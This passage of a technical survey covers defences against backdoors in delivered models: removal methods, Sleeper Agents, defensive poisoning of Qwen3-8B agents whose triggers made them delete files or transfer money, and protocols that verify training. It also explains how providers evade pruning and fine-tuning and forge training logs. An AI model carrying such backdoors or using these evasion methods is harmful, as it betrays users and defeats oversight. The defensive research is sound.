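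The checks marked "yes" can be run on a model trained from scratch, but their published scores may not hold for such a model. Microsoft's scanner, token look-up and Neural Sentinel were tested on existing models that researchers had fine-tuned or edited. A provider that does all the training can mix a few poisoned examples into a very large amount of ordinary text, as Zhang did. The model may then memorize them less strongly than it would in a fine-tuning run where half the examples are poisoned, which would leave less for Microsoft's scanner to extract.

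The user could ask the provider for an earlier saved version of the model and use it as the base for comparison. This would show changes made since then, but not a backdoor already in that version.

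## Removing a backdoor without finding it: experiments and proofs

A user who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can treat every delivered network as if it had one. The user processes the network or its inputs in a way that should stop any backdoor from working. The user doesn't have to decide whether the provider is honest, so a backdoor that no test can find may still be removable. But the processing must take much less work than training a new network, and it must do little harm to a network that has no backdoor.

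The user can check on the held-out set whether a removal method has harmed the network's performance. They would need the trigger to confirm that a backdoor is gone, so the evidence that these methods work comes from proofs and from experiments on laboratory networks with known triggers. Most of the methods adjust only the weights and would leave an architectural backdoor in place.

### Fine-pruning

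The best-known method comes from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, which shares two authors with *BadNets* and assumes the same transaction. *BadNets* had found neurons that responded to the trigger and stayed quiet on clean images. A user can look for quiet neurons without knowing the trigger:

1. Run the network on clean held-out examples and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
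2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean data.

Steps 1 to 3 are called pruning. The first deletions usually change nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use those neurons. The next deletions weaken the backdoor, and later ones damage the normal task. Liu and colleagues tried pruning on a face recognizer triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise pattern, and a road-sign network triggered by a Post-it note. The backdoors failed only after they had deleted 68–82% of the neurons in the layer. When they let accuracy fall by about 4%, attack success dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

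A provider who expects pruning can defeat it. In the researchers' own counterattack, the provider trains a clean network, prunes its quiet neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. It then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, adjusted to stay quiet. A user who prunes this network deletes the decoys and leaves the backdoor untouched. In the face network, accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23% by the time pruning began to affect the backdoor.

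Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. It changes a weight only if the weight affects the network's answers to the training examples, so fine-tuning on clean examples leaves neurons reserved for the trigger unchanged. If the provider has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean examples activate, in order to escape pruning, fine-tuning changes those neurons. Combining pruning and fine-tuning therefore covers both cases. The table gives the attack success rate after each treatment.

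| Network | Provider's attack | Untreated | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Prepared for pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests. It worked least well on road signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Fine-tuning took under an hour for a network design that can take six days to train from scratch.

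Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that their method removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the provider chose, and the provider might be able to choose them so that the backdoor survives the user's training. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, since it would amount to starting again from random weights, but nobody knew how much was enough. They tested only convolutional networks, so their results provide little evidence about language models.

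*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents a more recent pruning method for language models. The method reduced attack success by more than 95% on average across six models, while altering only 0.1% of the neurons and keeping about 97% of normal performance. But it first searches for tokens that behave like triggers, so it depends partly on finding the backdoor.

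### Fine-tuning, distillation and deliberate forgetting

Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely, even against the same attack. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned small image classifiers with BadNets backdoors. This cut the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 runs on BackdoorBench, a standard test suite, but in only one of eight runs in their own set-up, which used a slightly different network and fewer poisoned images. The average success rate after those eight runs was 37%. A user who fine-tunes a delivered network cannot tell which of these results they got.

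**Distillation** trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the delivered network's answers to clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger. The student starts from random weights, so it can learn the backdoor only from those answers, which should contain little information about it. This is close to the defence by relearning that Christiano and colleagues analysed. The drawback is that the user needs many clean inputs, though not labels for them, and enough computing power to train a network.

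Reese and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer resources, in which a teacher network guides the fine-tuning of an existing student instead of the training of a new one, using about 5% of the clean training data. Xu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, NAD, in the same two set-ups as fine-tuning. Afterwards, the attack still succeeded 1.4% of the time in BackdoorBench and 48% of the time in their own set-up.

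The TrojAI programme singled out two other methods as promising. **Selective Amnesia** uses the tendency of neural networks to forget an old task when they learn a new one. The user first trains the network on clean examples with random labels, which makes it forget both its normal task and the backdoor. The user then trains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples. These restore the normal task but contain no trigger, so they should not restore the backdoor.

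The other method relies on **neural collapse**, a pattern that appears late in the training of large classifiers. The network's internal features for each class gather around a central point, and these points become equally spaced, as do the final-layer weights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. Their method replaces the final layer with a randomly oriented but perfectly symmetric one, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on a small amount of clean data, which doesn't have to come from the original training set.

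#### TrojAI's removal rounds

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. Multiplying the two parts prevents a method from scoring well by destroying the network. For a clean network the first part counts as 1, so only the loss of accuracy matters.

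In the image round, a simple pruning method scored 0.52, leaving attack success at 24% and reducing the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. A system from the research institute SRI scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). It corrects the network's internal activity as each input arrives, without changing the weights. SRI trained it on 288 networks already known to be clean or backdoored, which an ordinary user would not have.

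Removal was much less effective on language models, where MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took the place of accuracy. The best submission on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, which overstates how well it removed backdoors. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven of the test models were clean, so a submission that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best submission's repairs, the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average, compared with 76% after an example submission. Another team got this down to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

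Reese and colleagues say that Selective Amnesia and the neural-collapse method both seemed to do well on fidelity, but they conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved scientific problem. A repair can reduce the threat, but the user can't be certain that none of the backdoor is left.

### Removal from language models and agents

The best-known negative result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They planted backdoors in language models and then applied the safety training methods of the time. These were fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. According to a summary by Huang, Puri and colleagues in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics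 in LLM Agents* (2026), backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

The result is almost three years old and showed that standard safety training could fail. It did not show that every repair must fail. Huang and colleagues tested another approach, called **defensive poisoning**. The user plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the provider's unknown backdoor.

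The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, as an agent for banking, office and everyday tasks. The original backdoors responded to triggers such as the user's location, network address or language, or a formal writing style. These backdoors made the agent take actions such as deleting files, transferring money or changing a password. Before any repair, they activated almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

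| Situation | Original backdoors removed |
|---|---|
| One original backdoor, after planting the user's own | about 56% |
| The same, after training the agent to ignore the user's trigger | 21 of 22 |
| The same, after training the agent to report the user's trigger and refuse | 14 of 18 |
| Two to four original backdoors, after planting the user's own | 28 of 78 |
| The same, after training the agent to ignore the user's trigger | 19 of 21 |

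When planting the second backdoor did not erase the original, the most common outcome was that the provider's trigger set off the user's chosen action instead of the provider's. Training against the user's own trigger then removed most of what was left. Across both kinds of training, 5 of 40 original backdoors still succeeded at least 5% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a user would not know whether their model's backdoor was one of the five.

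These results are much better than those of Boisvert and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, whose agents kept their backdoors through fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Planting and removing a second backdoor may disturb mechanisms that backdoors share in a way that training on clean examples does not. This is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

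Huang and colleagues also found that an original backdoor never survived intact when the user's trigger was of the same type, for instance when both were locations. The way they built the backdoors may partly explain this. Each agent announced its trigger with a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase. The experiments covered one model and one test environment, and none of the original backdoors were designed to resist this repair.

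Removing a backdoor's harmful action also does not necessarily remove the model's recognition of the trigger. In one repaired model, researchers examined which words each layer's activity promoted and found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the agent now behaved normally. They did not test whether later training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action.

### What a repair costs an honest network

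If backdoors are rare, a user who repairs every delivered network will mostly be repairing networks that have no backdoor. Published tests usually compare the clean accuracy of backdoored networks before and after the repair, so the measured change combines the effect of removing a backdoor with whatever the repair does to any network.

*TARE* separates out part of this with a "never-poisoned twin". The researchers train a second network with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images. They confirm that the trigger does not work on the twin, then apply the same repair to it. They call the accuracy the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

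In BackdoorBench's BadNets test, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored networks by 2.10 percentage points and that of their never-poisoned twins by 0.13, so a user whose provider was honest loses little by fine-tuning. Of the eight repairs tested, seven lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, with fine-tuning at the low end, and the eighth usually ruined the twin. The loss also depends on how much clean data the user has. Fine-pruning lowered a never-poisoned network's accuracy by 3.79 points when the user had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when the user had all of it.

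Xu and colleagues also explain why some repairs appear to improve a network. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, a configuration error prevented training from reducing its step size, so the networks were not fully trained when the repair began. Fine-tuning then completed the training and raised accuracy. When the researchers corrected this setting for an attack called WaNet, the average effect of three repairs on clean twins changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. When they introduced the same error into the BadNets test, a loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08. They also read 48 papers on defences in full and found two that relied on such gains to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

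Comparison with the twin does not show how much of the remaining accuracy loss comes from removing the backdoor. A backdoored network often starts with lower accuracy than its twin, and the effect of that difference depends on its cause. The method is useful to researchers rather than users, because a user who could train a twin would not need the delivered network. All the main results are for small image classifiers.

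### A backdoor that further training cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that fine-tuning cannot remove every backdoor. Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent, which calculates how the network's error would change if each weight alone moved slightly, then moves all the weights in the directions that reduce the error. If no small change to a single weight affects the output, the calculated changes are all zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

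A provider can arrange this with redundancy. As a simple picture, imagine a network that does each calculation three times and takes the majority result. Changing one weight spoils one copy, and the other two outvote it. The theorem says that anyone can convert a network N into a network N′ such that:

- N′ gives the same output as N for every input.
- N′ has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.
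- For every loss function ℓ, the gradient ∇ℓ is zero at the weights of N′, so no number of gradient descent steps changes it.

Any backdoor in N then survives this kind of training. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive it even without the conversion.

A user could still recognize such a network. Fine-tuning would leave every weight unchanged, which would be very odd for an ordinary network, and the additional layer would not match an agreed architecture. The theorem doesn't cover pruning or random changes to many weights at once. Its main value is in showing that a user can't assume enough clean training will eventually remove every backdoor.

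### Adding noise to the inputs

The same paper offers a defence that leaves the weights alone. For each input x, the user adds random noise many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and averages the outputs:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + z) over random z of size about σ

If the trigger changes an input x by much less than σ, the noisy copies of x and of the triggered input x′ cover almost the same region. The network's average outputs over the two sets of copies are then almost equal, so the trigger has little effect, however the provider designed the network. The averaged network is also nearly as accurate as the original if the correct answers do not change too abruptly between nearby inputs.

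To choose σ, the user needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger, because too little noise leaves the trigger working and too much makes the network inaccurate. A provider who knows σ can choose a larger trigger, or one of a different shape, such as a big change to a few pixels instead of a faint change to all. Goldwasser and colleagues show that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a damaged message, can make the signature backdoor withstand noise smaller than the trigger.

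*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider may also want a wrong answer for one particular input, such as a favoured person's tax return, without using a trigger. The provider can make the network wrong throughout the region around that input. The defence then fails because the network gives the same wrong answer on all the noisy copies. The region can still be small enough for an accuracy test to miss.

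### Self-correction: asking about other inputs

*Oblivious Defense* avoids this problem by running the network on random inputs elsewhere and computing the answer for the suspicious input from those outputs. It never relies on the network's output for the suspicious input or its neighbours. The idea comes from research in the 1980s and 1990s on correcting programs that are correct on most inputs.

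#### The linear case

Let f be the correct function and g the delivered network, which is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits, that adding two strings means adding each pair of bits and keeping only whether the result is odd, and that f is linear:

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

To find the answer for x, the user picks a random string r, with every string equally likely, and calculates

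g(x + r) − g(r)

If the network is right about both strings, this equals f(x + r) − f(r), which is f(x).

For example, let f be 1 if the first and third bits of a four-bit string add up to an odd number, and 0 if they add up to an even number. Take x = 1011, for which the correct answer is 0, and suppose x is a triggered input for which the network outputs 1. If the user draws r = 0110, then x + r = 1101. The correct answer is 1 for both r and x + r, and 1 − 1 = 0, so the user gets the right answer for x without submitting x.

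The random string r has probability e of being one of the inputs that the network gets wrong. So does x + r, because adding a fixed string to a uniformly random one gives another uniformly random string. The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is no more than the sum:

Pr[wrong answer for x] ≤ e + e = 2e

This limit applies to every x, including one the provider chose. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs could be wrong every time the user submits a triggered input directly. With self-correction, the chance of error on that input is at most 2%. The user can reduce it further by repeating the calculation with new random strings and taking the majority answer. With 11 repetitions, the chance of a wrong majority is at most about 3 in 100 million.

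The strings r and x + r are not independent, but the bound still holds because it only adds their separate chances of error. The bound also requires the network to be fixed before the user draws r. A provider that hosts the network could see both queries, subtract one from the other to recover x, and change its answers based on x.

#### What the guarantee means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a secure repair as one whose result is essentially the same no matter which sufficiently accurate network the provider delivers. The repaired system can still make mistakes, but the provider can't choose where. The user can check that the network is accurate enough by testing it on ordinary random examples. The main assumption is that the task's correct answers nearly follow a suitable mathematical rule. Since the method only needs answers from the network, it works even against backdoors that no white-box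 test can detect.

The paper proves versions of this result for three families of functions:

| Correct answers are close to | How the repair works | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of real numbers | Query two random points on a line through x and extend the line to x | Errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of input components, n |
| A polynomial of degree d | Query d + 1 points on such a line and fit a curve | Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |
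| A "Fourier-heavy" function of bits | Use the network to find which combinations of bits matter, then measure their effects on clean data | The network must already be very accurate |

The formula g(x + r) − g(r) does not work directly for real numbers within a limited range. Adding x to a random point may give a point outside the range, or in an area where the provider has concentrated the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points that are each uniformly distributed over the range and lie on a line with x. They cannot pick the points evenly along the line. Almost all the volume of a ball in many dimensions is close to its surface, so a uniformly distributed point is very rarely near the centre.

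Extending a line over a long distance magnifies small errors in the two known values. In the basic version, a user whose inputs have 1,000 components and who wants an answer correct to within 1 unit needs a network that is correct to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The provider can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted error. An improved version prevents the provider from pushing the average answer up or down, but it needs some correctly labelled examples and assumes that any noise in the labels is not malicious.

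The Fourier-heavy family includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. For some of these, the repair is faster than any known way to learn the function from examples. The network helps because the user can query it on any input, not just those in a fixed set of examples. The repair uses the network only to choose which combinations of input bits to measure, and takes the measurements from clean data. For functions that depend on about log n of the n input bits, the network's error rate must be at most roughly 1/n².

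#### Why image and language tasks are not known to qualify

Self-correction needs a rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for random other inputs. No such rule is known for recognizing photographs. If x is a picture of a cat and r is random static, the user cannot work out what x shows from the correct labels of r and x + r, if they have any. Adding random words to a question has the same problem.

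The random queries must also come from the kind of inputs on which the network is accurate. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, but photographs and sentences are a tiny and irregular part of all possible pixel patterns and word sequences. A network that is 99% accurate on photographs may give meaningless outputs on random pixels, and the e in the bound of 2e would then be its error rate on random pixels rather than the 1% on photographs.

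Credit scoring is a more promising candidate for self-correction than image classification, because a credit score might be close to a linear function of income, debt and a few other figures. But customers' figures are not evenly distributed, and a bank with enough labelled records could fit a linear function itself. Goldwasser and colleagues have no general test for which tasks are suitable, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that self-correction could eventually protect practical systems.

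## Checking how the network was trained: protocols and their costs

A user can ask for evidence that the provider carried out the agreed training, instead of examining or repairing the finished network. If the user fixes the architecture, the data, the algorithm, the starting weights and every random choice, an honest run has only one correct result, apart from small rounding differences. The user can then reject any other result without knowing what a backdoor looks like. In principle, this catches backdoors that no efficient test of the finished network could find.

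A user who could check the training by repeating the whole run would not need the provider. The user can instead repeat only parts of the run, pay someone else to repeat it, demand a mathematical proof, or rely on special hardware. These options differ greatly in cost and in whom the user has to trust.

### Replaying parts of the run

Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the provider keep a log of these steps. Every k steps it saves the weights, and it also records which examples each batch contained. To check a segment of the log, the user loads the saved weights W_t, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result, W′_t+k, with the weights that the provider saved at that point. The segment passes if

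d(W_t+k, W′_t+k) < δ

where d is the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The user needs a tolerance because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different machines. It has to be larger than those differences, but much smaller than the distance between two honest runs with different random numbers.

Jia and colleagues wanted to help owners prove that they had trained a model that was later stolen, and to check training distributed among untrusted computers. They argued that forging a training log takes at least as much computation as training the model. This would deter a provider who wants to avoid that computation, but one who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to do it.

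The argument about how much computation a forgery needs also turned out to be wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include most of the original researchers, produced false logs that passed the check with little computation. One weakness is the tolerance, δ. Many different sets of weights lie within it, so a passing segment shows only that the next set is plausible (*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, 2021). Another is the choice of segments. Jia and colleagues had suggested replaying the largest updates to save time, and an attacker who knows this rule can influence which updates the user checks. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024)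 still listed robustness to attackers and scaling to large models as unsolved.

If the user chooses segments at random after the provider has committed to its log, the provider can't predict which ones the user will replay. The chance of catching a false segment then follows the same formula as the chance that a test set contains a trigger. If half the log is false, ten replays catch a false segment 99.9% of the time. But a backdoor may need far fewer false segments. If the provider poisons 1% of them, ten replays find one only about 10% of the time, and the user needs about 300 for a 95% chance. A provider who edits the weights once may falsify only one segment, which ten random replays would have a 1% chance of including in a log of 1,000 segments.

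In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested random replay on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, together with a statistical comparison between the submitted run and one that the verifier had trained. The comparison detected strong tampering that affected every step, but only replay caught fabricated records that copied genuine statistics. The system rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Each replay check took under 1.5 seconds, but verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the network, mostly because of the verifier's own run. A user who lacks computing power therefore cannot use the full method. The simulated attackers poisoned labels, reversed updates or invented runs, but none planted a backdoor.

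#### Checking which data the provider used

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check on the training data that does not repeat any training. A network tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the user can test whether each saved set of weights does so on the examples that the log lists just before it. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the check resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. However, it works only for supervised learning, where the examples have labels or known answers, and the temporary improvement it looks for may not always occur.

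The method has a more serious weakness against backdoors. It can confirm that the provider used the listed examples, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that it could not reliably detect added data. The provider in *BadNets* plants a backdoor by adding data.

Liu and Sharma's own system keeps a signed record of every step. Software on the provider's computer fingerprints the batch, and the weights before and after each update. A fingerprint is a short string computed from data, and it will almost certainly change if the data does. The software links the record's entries so that nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. Fingerprinting billions of weights in full at every step would be slow, so the system uses a much smaller summary of them. Changing the weights without changing this summary requires altering many weights at once. The software also replays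 about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, while training continues.

The researchers tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In its most favourable setting, with training split across two graphics cards, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected when text had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

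The simulated attacks were spread evenly over the training run. Replaying 1% of updates would catch a provider who falsified 300 updates about 95% of the time, but one who falsified ten only about 10% of the time. It is unclear whether a backdoor planted in ten updates would survive the rest of the training. The user also has to trust the signing program, which runs on the provider's computer. The fast version protects it by scrambling its code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the provider can't imitate or modify it.

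### Why honest computers disagree

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 100 and 0.4 first gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and then adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

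Graphics cards divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of card divide them differently. An honest provider can therefore get different weights from two runs with the same data, software and random numbers, and the difference grows as training continues. Any tolerance wide enough to accept these differences also lets a dishonest provider deviate somewhat from the agreed training without being detected.

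Srivastava and colleagues remove the difference by calculating with extra digits and rounding after each layer. Both cards then usually get the same answer, but sometimes a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one card rounds it up and the other down. The provider therefore records how it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. This way, three types of NVIDIA card produced identical weights when training a 23-million-weight image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The provider needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

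The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, but the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. A dishonest provider could falsify some entries to choose among slightly different networks. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the provider too little freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

If everyone uses the same hardware, it is simpler to make the cards add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report that this added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead when training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 cards. The overhead can be much higher when a model is so large that several cards have to share each layer. There, the available settings reduced communication speed between cards by 64% to 89%.

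If training can be repeated exactly, the user can set the tolerance δ, which attackers had exploited, to zero. This does not make a random sample of steps any more likely to include a rare false one.

### Two providers and a referee

Repeating the whole training run would also catch rare false steps. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, a suspicious user asks an independent auditor to repeat the run. The user could also pay a second provider from the start and compare the two results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user with little computing power can settle a disagreement between providers, an approach known as refereed delegation.

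The user gives both providers the same program, data and starting weights. If they return identical networks, the user accepts the result. Otherwise, the user acts as referee:

1. **Find the interval.** Each provider sends fingerprints of its weights at, say, 20 evenly spaced points in the run. The user finds the first point at which they differ.
2. **Narrow it to one step.** The providers rerun only the interval before that point and send 20 more fingerprints. In a run of 8,000 steps, this narrows the dispute to 400 steps, then 20, then one. Each provider reruns about 5% of the training.
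3. **Narrow it to one operation.** A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The providers send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of each, and the user finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. **Decide who is right.** If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the user consults the agreed program. If they disagree about its inputs, the user traces these back to earlier results that both accepted. If they disagree only about its output, the user carries out that one operation.

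The user's calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If at least one provider is honest, the user is guaranteed to get the correct network.

This guarantee requires honest providers to get exactly the same answer, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of additions on every graphics card. On one type of card, the software added 67% to the time needed to train a language model with 1 billion weights. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With two providers, the total computing time is about 3.3 times that of one ordinary run for the smaller model and 4.5 times for the larger. The ordinary runs used 32-bit numbers, but much modern training uses shorter, faster ones, so the real difference may be larger.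 The software also supported only one graphics card per provider.

The method fails if both providers deliver the same backdoored network, because then there is no dispute to settle. They might conspire, or both might rent computers from a data centre that an intruder has compromised. A user should therefore choose providers that share as little as possible.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

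A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The user relies on cryptographic assumptions instead of trusting a second provider or a chip maker. Secrecy may not matter to a user who supplied the data and will receive the weights, but such proofs are also quick to check.

The provider first commits to the data and starting weights by publishing fingerprints of them. For each step, it then proves that it correctly computed the network's outputs, the resulting changes and the new weights. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. The sumcheck technique verifies a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum with a billion terms needs only about 30. In each round, the provider must answer a random challenge consistently with its previous answers, and a false sum almost certainly leads to a contradiction. For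 functions that are hard to express as sums and products, the provider proves that its values appear in an agreed table.

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a provider that swaps in an unapproved example, skips an update or changes a setting has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. Because such a proof covers every step, it would also expose a single edit to the weights, which random replay would probably miss. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that give up this advantage to save work by proving only a random sample of the training.

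The main obstacle is the amount of computation the provider must do. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. Kaizen (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. The largest model with a proved training step has 13 billion weights, but the proof covers only LoRA fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights on one graphics card. Proving a step with a single training example took between 122 and 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The user could check the result in under four seconds.

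Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving such a step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. Proving one pass through 10,000 examples, at 249 seconds each, would take about 29 days on one card, not counting the commitments. Xia and colleagues list a much shorter time for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, between 17 and 31 seconds per step on two to four cards, but they give no model size, so the two systems are hard to compare.

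These proofs also use slightly different arithmetic from ordinary training. Graphics cards normally round floating-point numbers as they go, whereas the proof systems approximate them with whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof therefore does not describe what the hardware did. A user can partly avoid the problem by accepting only the weights that the proof covers and testing whether the approximation has made them less accurate.

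Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would prove randomly selected training steps in the original arithmetic. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, excluding the cost of generating the proofs. Nobody has built it yet, and the researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years.

A user should also check what a "proof of training" covers. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test examples, then proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The protocol is useful when the weights must stay secret, but it tests only accuracy, so an accurate network with a backdoor could pass.

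### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. In **remote attestation**, the processor sends a remote user a fingerprint of the program it loaded, signed with a secret key linked to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If the program also includes fingerprints of the training data and final weights in a signed statement, the user can connect the delivered network to a particular training run.

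The user then has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the protected area and the physical security of the processor, which is usually in the provider's building. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from a single graphics card can destroy the guarantee for every client. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a few companies control this technology, which would be a problem for checks between rival countries. This control matters less to a business that already trusts the same manufacturer with its own computers.

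Xia and colleagues describe secure hardware as fast but don't report its measured overhead. Srivastava and colleagues mention a performance penalty on NVIDIA's H100 but don't quantify it either. The penalty is probably far smaller than the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof, since the hardware performs the training directly and does not have to prove each calculation. But attestation shows only which program ran. If that program adds poisoned examples, the attestation report will be genuine and the network will still have a backdoor, so someone the user trusts has to read the code.

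### Signed models and provenance records

A provider can also sign the finished model file. The signature shows that someone with the provider's signing key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects the user from an attacker who replaces the model on a download site, but not from a dishonest provider, who can sign a backdoored network, or from an intruder who altered the network before the provider signed it.

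A **provenance record** adds details of the model's history, such as its base model, datasets and training code version. A signature on the record shows who made these statements, but the user needs other evidence to know whether they are true. Liu and Sharma's chain, for example, is more informative than an ordinary signed record because the software also replays some of the steps.

Signatures and records take little effort to provide and are still worth requesting. If a backdoor is discovered later, the user can use them to show which file the provider delivered and what the provider promised about the training, and to find other networks that came from the same base model.

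The table compares the methods. Costs are multiples of an ordinary run unless stated otherwise.

| Method | What the user must trust | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay with a reference run (Nguyen and colleagues) | That the sample includes a false segment | 1.5–2.3 for the verifier | 500,000 weights |
| Signed record with 1% replay (Liu and Sharma) | The signing program on the provider's computer | Up to 1.19 | 2 billion |
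| Full repeat by an auditor (Srivastava and colleagues) | At least one auditor | 1.2–1.4 for the provider, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 117 million |
| Two providers and a referee (Arun and colleagues) | At least one provider | About 3.3–4.5 in total | 8 billion, LoRA only |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Cryptographic assumptions | About 1,000 per step | 13 billion, LoRA only |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer, the processor's security and the program | No measured figure | No measured figure |
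| Signature or provenance record | The provider | Very small | Any size |

### Who chooses the random numbers

A backdoored network can pass all these checks if the provider chose the random numbers, as in the random-features backdoor. Anyone who repeats the training from those numbers will get the same backdoored network, and a proof that the provider calculated correctly will be valid. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing proofs as showing that a network came from the training data and a random seed, a short number from which software generates all the other random numbers it needs. Such a proof doesn't rule out the backdoor if the provider could choose the starting values freely.

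Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this:

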